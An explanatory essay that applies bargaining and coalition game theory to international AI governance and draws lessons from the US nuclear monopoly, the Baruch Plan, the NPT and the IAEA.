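The solution is *x* = 71.4 and *y* = 35.7. If A opens, it asks for 71 and B accepts 29. If B opens, A still gets 64, so most of A's advantage comes from patience and only a little from making the first offer. When offers follow each other very quickly, the advantage of opening disappears and the split settles at 68 to 32. Two equally patient sides would then get 50 each, as in the Nash solution.

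The models differ in how they treat an alternative that a side can take only by leaving for good. In Rubinstein's model, an alternative worth 20 is useless to B, because B can already get 29 by staying and A knows it. If the alternative is worth 40, A has to offer 40. The Nash solution, with A's outside option at zero, gives B 60 in the first case and 70 in the second. The Nash calculation suits a state that keeps building AI while it negotiates, because that state collects its payoff for as long as the talks last. It exaggerates the power of a firm that threatens to move abroad, because the firm has to leave to carry out the threat.

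In Rubinstein's model, each side knows how patient the other is, so they agree immediately. Governments rarely have that information, which is one reason their talks can take a long time.

### Dividing the gains among several players

With three or more players, some may be able to make a deal without the others. The Shapley value measures how much each player adds to a coalition. It is the average amount by which a player raises the coalition's value when it joins, taken over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time.

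A hypothetical project is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It needs a chip supplier, a frontier firm and one of two interchangeable universities. The four players can join in 24 orders. In each order, exactly one player is pivotal, meaning that its joining makes the coalition able to succeed. The chip supplier is pivotal in the six orders in which it joins last and the four in which it joins third, after the firm and one university. Its share of the project's value is therefore 10/24, or 5/12, and so is the firm's. Each university is pivotal only in the two orders in which it joins third, after the supplier and the firm, so its share is 1/12.

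If the universities bargain as one, the project has three players, all of them necessary. Each is pivotal when it joins last, so each gets 1/3. Bargaining together doubles the universities' combined share from 1/6 to 1/3, even though they have acquired no new skill or equipment.

A chip supplier can lose its position just as easily. Suppose the project needs one university, one firm and at least one chip supplier.

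| Number of chip suppliers | Share of each supplier | Share of all suppliers together | Share of the firm and of the university, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| 3 | 1/30 | 1/10 | 9/20 |

A sole chip supplier gets a share of 1/3, but its share falls to 1/12 when a second supplier enters, even though its chips are as good as before.

The core contains only those divisions that no group can improve on by leaving and working on its own. In the game with two universities, the Shapley value gives the supplier, the firm and the first university a total of 11/12. Those three can complete the project without the second university and share the whole 1, so they have a reason to drop it. The second university can keep its place by asking for less than 1/12, but the first can then ask for even less, and the bidding stops only when both get nothing. Interchangeable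 universities therefore get zero in the core, as do interchangeable chip suppliers.

The supplier and the firm can split what is left in any way and stay in the core, even if the firm gets everything. If the universities merge, any division among the three players is in the core too. An irreplaceable player could get all of the gains or none, depending on outside options, patience and the ability to commit.

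The two measures don't always conflict. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives convexity as the condition under which the Shapley value is certain to lie in the core. A game is convex if a player contributes at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Interchangeable players break this condition, because a university that adds 1 to a coalition of the supplier and the firm adds nothing once the other university has joined.

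Which measure is more useful depends on what the players can do to each other. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which studies how to pay the creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content, uses a version of the core because the Shapley value can leave a group of creators with an incentive to withdraw. International bargaining is usually similar, since states and firms can choose their partners. The Shapley value is more accurate when something limits the bidding, as when one university can't do all the work alone or when the two universities have agreed not to undercut each other.

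Showing that the project needs what a country supplies is not enough to establish that the country has decisive bargaining power. If two suppliers compete, both may lack bargaining power even though their product is essential. They may be very strong, however, if they belong to an alliance that sets a common policy, because they then count as one player.

### Regulators, model makers and parliaments

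In the models so far, the players differ only in what they contribute. Governments and firms also have different powers, and one often has to act before the other.

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first, anticipating that the follower will then make its best reply. The paper does not estimate payoffs, so the payoffs in the following table are invented, with the regulator's listed first.

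| | Firm is careful | Firm is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Strict testing | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Light testing | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |

If both choose at the same time, the regulator prefers light testing whatever the firm does, because tests are expensive. The firm's best reply is to rush, so the regulator gets 1 and the firm gets 3. If the regulator commits to strict testing first, the firm does better by being careful, which raises the regulator's payoff to 3 and lowers the firm's to 2.

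Zhang and colleagues want firms to lead in most civilian uses, such as shopping recommendations, where a failed experiment does little harm and officials can't foresee how the technology will develop. Regulators should lead in military and safety-critical uses, and for any system above a set capability threshold. Leaders can also offer incentives. In the table, a payment of slightly more than 2 for careful work would persuade the firm to be careful under light testing. The regulator would keep slightly less than 2, which is better than 1 but worse than what it gets from strict testing.

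Making the regulator the leader in the model doesn't mean it can commit to its tests. Once the firm has been careful, the regulator would rather relax the tests and get a payoff of 4. A firm that expects this will be hasty from the start. To prevent this, the regulator needs a law or a budget that makes relaxing the tests difficult, and the firm needs to believe that the law will last. The model also has only one regulator. If several governments write rules and the firm can choose where to operate, each government has to consider what the others will offer.

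Laufer and colleagues study a bargain between a generalist firm, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm, which adapts it to a field such as medicine or law. They agree how to share the revenue, then the generalist invests, and then the specialist does. In one illustration, the generalist takes 80% and brings the product's performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. Revenue equals performance, so they receive 20 and 5 before costs.

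Because each side chooses its investment after the bargain, a side that could dictate the terms may not want all the revenue. Suppose, using invented costs, that the generalist spends *a*²/400 to reach a performance of *a*, and the specialist spends *d*²/100 to add *d*. If the specialist takes all the revenue, the generalist has no reason to invest. The specialist then invests alone, reaches a performance of 50 and keeps 25 after costs. If the specialist takes half, the generalist invests enough to reach 100, and the specialist adds 25 and keeps about 56 after costs. In AI governance, a government that takes too much from a developer or a university may likewise discourage investment and so reduce the amount it can take.

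Laufer and colleagues also find that generalists share revenue with specialists whose costs are much higher than their own, because a specialist can refuse the deal. Refusal by the only specialist stops the product altogether, while refusal by one of many closes only one market. Among specialists, contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it unchanged, and abstainers stay out. The analysis assumes everyone knows everyone else's costs, which is doubtful for frontier models.

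Governments must also bargain with people at home. In 1988, Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators need an agreement that the other country will accept and that their own parliament or voters will ratify. Suppose two countries, A and B, are dividing 100 and each has an outside option of 20, so the Nash solution is 50 each. If A's parliament will reject anything below 60, B should accept 40 rather than fall back on 20, so A's government gains 10 from being weak at home.

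The advantage has a limit. If the parliament insisted on 85, B would get at most 15, and there would be no deal. B also has to believe in the constraint. A government with a large majority that claims its parliament won't let it concede more gives B reason to doubt the claim and hold out. A government too weak to win its parliament's vote may sign a treaty in good faith and then fail to ratify it, which makes its partners less willing to make concessions for its signature next time.

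### Do more players make agreement harder?

Many people assume that they do, and that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons partly for this reason. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives the argument its most explicit form. The players it lists in AI are laboratories, technology companies, universities and research institutions, nations and open-source communities. According to Dasdan, restraint fails when five conditions hold:

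- Several players choose independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
- Seeking an advantage pays each player more, whatever the others do.
- Every player would be better off if all held back than if none did.
- Barriers such as the lack of a world authority or of reliable verification prevent enforcement.

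Dasdan proves that, given the first two conditions, the other three are necessary and sufficient for universal defection to be the only equilibrium, to be worse for everyone than universal restraint, and to persist. The theorem applies to any number of players from two up. With two players, the first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma, and nothing in the proof implies that the result gets worse as more players join.

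The claim about the number of players comes from a separate index of difficulty. Dasdan rates each condition at 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, multiplies the five ratings and takes the fifth root. Transformative AI scores 3,981. Nuclear security, climate change and bank runs all score 1,000, although Dasdan gives nuclear security the lowest rating for number of players and bank runs the highest. If AI had as few players as nuclear security, its score would fall to 1,585, so the number of players accounts for most of the gap between them. It explains none of the gap between AI and climate change, which have the same rating for number of players. But the ratings are Dasdan's own judgements in what he calls a preliminary working paper, and the formula weights every condition equally, so the index can't be used to test which condition matters most.

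Two of Dasdan's applications, bank runs and AI, don't fit the theorem. Dasdan lists bank runs among the cases that meet all five conditions, but a depositor who expects everyone else to stay calm has no reason to withdraw. A bank run is a coordination game, which is why deposit insurance can prevent one just by reassuring people. On AI, Dasdan argues that racing is bad even for the winner, who would probably deploy an unsafe system, so winning has a negative expected value. If that is true, a player whose rivals are all holding back should hold back too, and the third condition fails.

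More players make agreement harder when a single defector can ruin it. In the worked race between two countries with a shared cost of 20, each had to be 60% confident that the other would cooperate. If a five-member pact needs the same overall confidence and its members decide independently, each must be about 88% confident that any given other member will cooperate. With ten members, the figure is about 94%.

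The number of countries matters much less when an agreement doesn't need all of them. Suppose restraint takes 3.5 from a country's payoff and adds 1 to every country's, including its own. Three countries that hold back together would lose 0.5 each. Four would gain 0.5 each, and none of them would leave, because the other three would then stop holding back. A fifth member would do better to leave, because the other four would continue and it would still benefit from their restraint. The stable coalition therefore has four members whether the world contains ten countries or a hundred. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of process step by step, with countries joining or leaving an environmental coalition until it stops changing. In the example, a coalition of ten would lose members one at a time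 until four remained. The agreement would survive but achieve far less than all ten could together.

Extra players can help if they are substitutes for one another. Suppose a project needs a chip supplier, a firm and a university, and each candidate has a 70% chance of agreeing to join. Adding a second candidate university raises the project's chance of success from 34% to 45%, because one university's refusal no longer blocks it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models US pressure on Denmark over Greenland as a game in which NATO members can restrain the US only if enough of them take part. When language models played the game, adding Russia as a spoiler reduced escalation from 22.2% to 16.1%, contrary to the prediction. This is weak evidence about real governments, but it shows how a hostile outsider might lead the others to cooperate.

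Proposals for AI treaties depend on which of these structures applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council and recommends keeping the number of parties small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a pact to halt superintelligence can work without worldwide membership if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. In both proposals, the countries that matter most are those that could build a dangerous system or supply someone who could.

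Dasdan replies that better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, as DeepSeek showed with its models in early 2025. If that continues, a pact built around chips will have to include more and more players to keep working.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers would like to be players that an agreement needs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines them more narrowly than usual, as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but can still influence how firms deploy models and what firms must prove about them. Such a jurisdiction can't regulate a model during development. The firm can often sell an identical model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, such as risk assessments. Bargaining with market access may therefore get these jurisdictions better evidence about a model without changing the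 model itself.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes the most ambitious proposal, a coalition that would start without either superpower and try to turn middle powers' weak position into a veto over superintelligence. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, all members would raise the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population.

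The proposal relies on assumptions it shares with a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, in which access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. Once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Middle powers then have little choice but to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty, so they should act before that point. As the coalition grows, staying outside it becomes a greater disadvantage. Eventually each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and racing would give way to cooperation.

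These assumptions make the coalition attractive but also hard to enforce. In RAND's worked example, first place was worth 100, second place 40, and racing improved a country's payoff by 12 before counting the shared danger. A penalty above 12 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If first place were worth 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 192. The proposal's designers accept that even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believes that total victory is close, so the coalition would have to form early, when governments have the least evidence of the danger.

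The 20% threshold is meant to be high enough to put pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one. GDP may be the wrong measure, because a small group that included the Netherlands could restrict far more AI hardware than a large group of rich countries with no role in making chips.

A superpower could also approach the members separately. In the four-country example, each member gains only 0.5 by staying, so an outsider could break up the agreement by offering one of them slightly more. Coalitions of the minimum size discourage free-riding because every member knows that its departure would end the agreement, but this also makes them the easiest to break up. Penalties for leaving would increase the offer needed, but they might also discourage countries from joining.

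Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers, or "bridge powers", build AI together by pooling researchers, specialised data and computing power, and that they concentrate on reliable systems for industries that need them. The Initiative expects Europe and its partners to have enough combined computing power for frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment.

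Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more doubtful about scale. Five US technology companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and no coalition of middle powers could match that. These views are compatible if the coalition aims for a good alternative rather than the best model. In the first bargaining example, the weaker side's share rose from 35 to 45 when its outside option rose from 20 to 40, even though that option was still below its rival's 50.

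Members also have to decide whether to pool the same resource or specialise in different ones. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends a minimum of shared computing power together with "coordinated specialisation", in which each state contributes what it does best. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also favours partnerships based on complementary strengths. Specialising makes each member harder to replace, which gives it a larger claim on the gains but also makes the coalition fragile. If five members are each 90% reliable and the project needs all five, the coalition has a 59% chance of holding together. If they pool computing power and any four are enough, the chance is 92%. Sharing computing power therefore helps protect the project against the loss of a member, even if the coalition will never own as much computing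 power as the United States.

A middle power can also bargain alone between the superpowers. Suppose it controls something that creates a total gain of 1 whether it deals with one superpower or both. Its Shapley value is 2/3, and in the core it gets the whole gain, because the superpowers bid against each other. If it promises to deal with only one of them, its Shapley value falls to 1/2. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists this kind of alignment as one available strategy. The smaller state commits fully to one superpower's ecosystem and in return gets guaranteed access, security and lower costs. That may be a good bargain for a state with nothing scarce to sell, since it has little leverage to give up.

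*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that "swing states" can gain influence because AI systems are opaque. When nobody can fully inspect a model, governments rely on procedures such as certification, and an intermediate state can help run them, but only if both superpowers accept its services. In a *GPS-Bench* simulation of the 2022 US chip controls, language models played 13 actors and formed 77 coalitions, none of which spanned the divide between the United States and China. The swing states joined the Western bloc. The models had received each actor's documented record, so they may have reproduced existing alliances, but those alliances would also limit a real broker.

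### The missing inputs

The shares in these examples all follow from assumed payoffs. The project's value is set at 1 in the four-player game to keep the fractions easy to read. A government would have to estimate that value, and its partners might estimate it differently. It would also have to compare unlike things, such as a military advantage and a lower risk of disaster, before it could work out what half of the surplus was.

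The list of irreplaceable players is just as uncertain, because most suppliers have a substitute of some kind. Suppose a project needs one firm and one university, and is worth 100 with the best chips and 60 with the next best. The best supplier's Shapley value is about 18, compared with 33 if it had no competitor and 8 if its competitor were equally good. In the core, it can get at most 40, the value its chips add over the next best. If the weaker supplier improves until the project is worth 90 with its chips, that maximum falls to 10. Estimating a chip supplier's bargaining power therefore requires knowing how much worse the next-best chips are and how long the buyer would have to wait for better ones.

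## Historical evidence from the US nuclear monopoly and nuclear arms control

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first atomic test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. Backovsky and Bryson write in *Going Nuclear?* that it also produced almost half of the world's GDP immediately after the war. The United States tried and failed to use this position to secure a permanent agreement on atomic energy. The agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons came later, when several countries already had them.

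### What the United States asked for

Some US officials expected the monopoly to be short. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American proposals from 1944 onwards. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and that the United States could not keep the raw materials to itself. In November 1945 Bush proposed an exchange in stages. A United Nations agency would first spread basic science, inspections would follow, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

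James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a version of this plan in December. He had earlier taken a harder line, but changed his mind when he realised the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. This is only one official's experience over a few months, but it is unusually direct evidence of how much the monopoly helped the US in negotiations.

The most detailed American plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes the report's unanimous finding that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection. Inspectors would have to tell acceptable uses of nuclear science from unacceptable ones, and rival nations would argue over every case. The consultants therefore wanted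 an international Atomic Development Authority to own the mines and carry out all the dangerous work, while countries could still run power stations.

The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. In bargaining terms, this would keep the countries' outside options roughly equal. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended on American and Soviet cooperation because it relied on openness rather than immediate punishment.

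The financier Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan tougher. He presented it on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. He also left mining and refining to private industry. Most importantly for the bargaining, his plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States could then have stopped, an option that Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

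Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would renounce atomic weapons, which only the United States had, and destroy its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

Each plan asked the other side to make the first large concession. Negotiators can often solve this problem by splitting an exchange into small steps, so that a partner who stops early gains little. That was hard to do here because a government can't take back a survey of its uranium once a rival has seen it. Bombs also don't lose their value evenly as a country gives them up, since a country with two bombs still has a monopoly if nobody else has any. A State Department plan from December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, but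 Baruch went back to a strict sequence that favoured the United States.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Backovsky and Bryson call this a Soviet veto, but it was formally an abstention with the same effect. Baruch had concentrated on the Security Council veto, which was probably worthless anyway, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. The commission lingered until 1952 (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026).

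### Why a temporary monopoly is a weak card

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows why sole possession of the bomb might bring so little. Two states divide something worth 100 a year. If they bargained afresh every year, the follower would be strong enough to get 20 in each of the first four years and 50 from the fifth year on, once it had caught up. Each state values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff this year, which is a discount factor of 0.9.

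The leader offers a permanent settlement. To find the lowest share the follower would accept, add up what it expects without one. The first four years have a combined weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or 3.439, and all later years together have a weight of 6.561. The follower therefore expects

20 × 3.439 + 50 × 6.561 = 396.8.

A permanent share of *s* is worth 10*s*, because the weights add up to 10. The follower will accept nothing below 39.7, or about 40% of the yearly value, although its present strength justifies only 20%. The next table shows the results for different dates at which the follower catches up.

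| The follower catches up | Lowest permanent share it accepts |
|---|---|
| From the second year | 47% |
| From the fifth year | 40% |
| From the eleventh year | 30% |
| Never | 20% |

A monopoly therefore gives its holder a strong bargaining position only if both sides expect it to last. President Harry Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, despite Oppenheimer's arguments that they soon would. A leader that believes this will consider 20% a fair offer, while a follower that knows its own programme is going well will hold out for 40%. The Soviet test of 1949 proved Truman wrong and surprised most US intelligence officers and military planners.

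Correct forecasts would not have been enough for a deal either. Suppose both sides expect the follower to catch up in the fifth year, and a permanent settlement would save each side 4 a year in arms spending. Both would gain from a 60–40 split in the leader's favor if it lasted. But in the fifth year the follower will be strong enough to demand 50, whatever it has signed. Counting later years for less, the leader would average about 53 a year under the settlement. Without one, it could take 80 a year while its lead lasted and would average 56 even after paying for its weapons, so it would refuse the deal.

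This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. The follower could solve it by binding itself not to use its future strength, but sovereign states have few ways to do so. Oppenheimer's group wanted an international body to own all dangerous nuclear plants, which would have been one way.

A leader can also try to stop the follower from catching up. In the example, keeping 80 for good is worth nearly 20 a year more than having it fall to 50, so a leader might consider a preventive war if it was sure of winning and expected to lose less than that in the fighting. The United States did not start such a war. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, which could not have guaranteed victory with small losses over a country the size of the Soviet Union.

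The commitment problem fits the events of 1946, but so do other explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the negotiations had more than enough reasons to fail. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda, as were the Soviets. Some historians suspect that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start, while the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it a serious attempt.

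A single case can't separate these causes or show how often a technological monopoly will fail to bring an agreement, and one large shock might have changed the outcome. The case can still refute the claim that sole possession is always enough to set the terms. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying the decisions within the episode, such as Byrnes's change of mind, rather than treating the outcome as the main evidence. This works better for Washington than for Moscow, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

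### What did produce agreements

The arms race that Baruch had warned of took place. The superpowers' arsenals grew to more than 10,000 warheads by 1959. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in October 1964.

Cooperation began with a more modest offer in 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, an initiative to share the civilian benefits of nuclear technology. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civilian uses and guard against military ones. China's nuclear test then gave governments a reason to go further, and they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. Under the treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and agree to admit inspectors. In return, they receive help with peaceful nuclear energy.

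The superpowers' relative position had changed since 1946. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. This corresponds to the period in the worked example after the follower has caught up, when neither side expects a large shift in power and so neither has much reason to wait for better terms.

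The treaty also required less of the superpowers than Baruch's plan would have, because they kept their weapons while other countries accepted the restrictions. Cheating mattered less because the tenth country to acquire a bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first.

### Collusion between rivals

In 2015, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained the non-proliferation regime as collusion between the superpowers. The superpowers cooperated at the expense of other states while remaining rivals, like two firms that agree to keep prices high. Each was tempted to cheat where its friends were concerned since, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, a major power has reason to supply military technology to a friendly state or to ignore its violations.

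The following payoffs are invented to show the logic and do not come from Coe and Vaynman. Each superpower gains 3 a year if its own ally has a bomb and loses 10 a year if its rival's ally has one. The table gives one superpower's yearly payoff.

| | Rival restrains its ally | Rival lets its ally arm |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains its own ally | 0 | −10 |
| It lets its own ally arm | 3 | −7 |

If this game is played only once, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and both allies get the bomb. But the superpowers dealt with each other for decades. If one of them lets its ally arm, it gains 3 a year until the rival's ally is armed too, and loses 7 a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if the rival takes more than eleven years to respond. Restraint is therefore fairly easy to sustain between two patient powers that can watch each other.

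Superpowers find it harder to collude against proliferation when other countries can supply the technology, because a superpower's restraint then does less to keep its rival's ally unarmed. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that collusion would work as well in a world with several great powers. They also stress how much effort it took to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers protected countries that complied and threatened those that didn't, and some scholars think the United States gave non-proliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe.

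Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They draw on a second model by Coe and Vaynman (2020), which explains why rivals so rarely limit their own weapons. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help an enemy plan an attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is enough to verify compliance and still safe for the inspected country.

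RAND's race model can be used to roughly quantify this trade-off. With a shared cost of 5, a country's payoff was 70 from joint restraint, 77 from racing alone and 65 from joint racing. If the probability that inspectors catch a cheater equals the share of its programme they can see, and being caught lowers its payoff by 10, they must see at least 70% of the programme to bring the expected payoff from cheating down to the 70 it would get from restraint.

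The agreement is worth 5 to each country, the difference between 70 and 65. If full inspection would expose secrets worth 4, the country loses 2.8 when inspectors see 70% of the programme, so it can sign. If the secrets are worth 10, it loses 7 at 70% and will tolerate at most 50%. No level of inspection then satisfies both requirements. A harsher penalty can make agreement possible. If the penalty for being caught were 20, inspectors would need to see only 35% of the programme, and the country would lose 3.5.

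The NPT largely avoided this problem for the superpowers, because its intrusive inspections applied to countries without nuclear weapons. Even in those countries, a visit to a nuclear power station revealed little about the armed forces.

### Leadership and a legitimate agency

Backovsky and Bryson argue that the success of non-proliferation, often credited to American power, depended on both US strategic leadership and a legitimate agency, and that each needed the other. The United States had the resources and influence to get other countries to take part, and the IAEA could inspect those countries without appearing to serve American policy.

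One analysis attributes the legitimacy of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to a secretariat independent enough to act as an honest broker. Its main example is from 2003, when the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The agency also combines political authority with technical skill. It runs its own laboratories and gives countries practical help as well as inspecting them.

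The IAEA was founded 13 years before the NPT entered into force. It greatly strengthened its inspections during the 1960s, and by 1970 it was ready to check compliance with a treaty that hadn't existed when it was founded. Backovsky and Bryson conclude that governments should set up an AI agency now, before they agree on what it will enforce. They think the existing Global Partnership on AI could do the job only with a much stronger mandate.

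The dates support part of this argument. The IAEA existed for 11 years before governments signed the NPT, so an agency alone was not enough, and a treaty with inspections plainly needed inspectors. It is less certain that the inspectors had to be independent. Autonomy protected the agency's credibility but did not enable it to restrain its strongest member, the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003.

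The argument also gives little weight to the Soviet Union, which is essential in Coe and Vaynman's account. If Soviet cooperation was as necessary as US leadership and the agency, the latter two each have a Shapley value of one third rather than one half. The United States had also been willing to lead in 1946, when it was relatively stronger, but it achieved nothing without Soviet cooperation.

Other critics, as Backovsky and Bryson summarise them, argue that the US strategy of containing nuclear technology reduced the danger more than cooperative governance did. This history alone can't show how much each contributed, because American pressure and IAEA inspections operated together from 1957 onwards.

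The objection from Emery-Xu and colleagues is more damaging to the comparison with AI. The IAEA inspects mostly regional powers, and great powers have never accepted anything so invasive. For AI, the United States and China may be the countries that most need inspecting. The agency's record is therefore much better evidence of how strong countries can supervise weaker ones than of how they might supervise each other.

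### How far the comparison reaches AI

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English, and followed up their references. She included only studies that focused on AI risk or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. The studies fall into four problem areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

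Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Designers can also learn what to avoid from failures such as the Baruch Plan. Here, differences between the technologies can be as informative as similarities, because they can reveal that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, the ambitious plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss equally ambitious ones today.

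This finding describes how researchers use the analogy, not whether their recommendations would work. The selection rules also favour people who thought the comparison worth making, since a short article that dismissed it without examining a nuclear case would not have qualified. Anyone who wants to copy a nuclear institution still needs to know which differences matter for that institution.

Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies lead in AI. Private ownership adds parties to the negotiations but doesn't rule out an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that began partly to ensure fair competition among nuclear firms and later concentrated on stopping proliferation. American chemical companies backed the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could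 have cost them $600 million a year. Private ownership may also help with monitoring, since a government can let outsiders inspect a company more easily than its own defence ministry. But these precedents mostly restricted how firms traded or certified their products, while a limit on frontier AI would restrict the product on which a developer's whole business depends.

Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen AI model can be copied any number of times. Backovsky and Bryson reply that computing is still physical, because it needs chips, energy and buildings. Their argument works for training, which takes far more hardware than running the finished model. A treaty could therefore restrict who builds advanced models and still fail to stop a leaked model from spreading.

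Better algorithms weaken even the control over training. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate from computer vision that the computing power needed to train a model halves every six months. At that rate, a model that needs 64 units of compute today would need one unit three years from now, so a compute limit set today would soon no longer cover it. Nuclear inspectors have never faced such a rapid fall in the amount of material they must track.

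**Verification.** Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is training a medical model or a military one. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for military use. This corresponds to the case in the example above where the secrets are worth 10 and no level of inspection works.

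Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz includes, is more hopeful. He thinks governments could reduce the difficulty to a level they have managed before if they focus on chips and develop the methods early. The two positions partly concern different agreements. Counting chips reveals less than reading code, but it can enforce only a limit on computing power, and governments can't use it to learn what a rival's model is for.

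The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what atomic bombs could do, and nothing comparable has created agreement on the dangers of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe credit fear of the bomb with helping to make the radical plans of 1946 politically possible. Those plans still failed, although the commission voted only sixteen months after the bombings. China's 1964 nuclear test destroyed no city, but it helped lead to a successful treaty by showing both superpowers that their exclusive position was disappearing. A disaster may lead governments to negotiate, but whether they agree depends on what each expects to gain or lose.

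A less familiar difference between nuclear weapons and AI may matter more for bargaining. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its security. This helped the superpowers accept limits on their deployed warheads in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point of diminishing returns for AI. If each advance keeps shifting power, rivals never reach the stable period in which the nuclear agreements became possible, and the commitment problem recurs with every new generation of models.

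### Three designs from the nuclear precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three ways governments could deliberately control the most powerful AI. Under the first, which they call NPT+, a small club of leading powers would keep the technology from spreading, agree among themselves on norms for its use and share the economic benefits with everyone else. Under the second, verifiable limits, all countries would accept a cap on development, which governments or an international agency would enforce. The third is an international monopoly, an updated version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

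| Design | Who gives up most | Nuclear precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | Countries outside the club | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Club members can keep racing |
| Verifiable limits | The leading powers | None that bound the great powers | Inspection may reveal too much or catch too little |
| International monopoly | Every country with its own advanced AI | The plan of 1946, which failed | One country could capture the monopoly |

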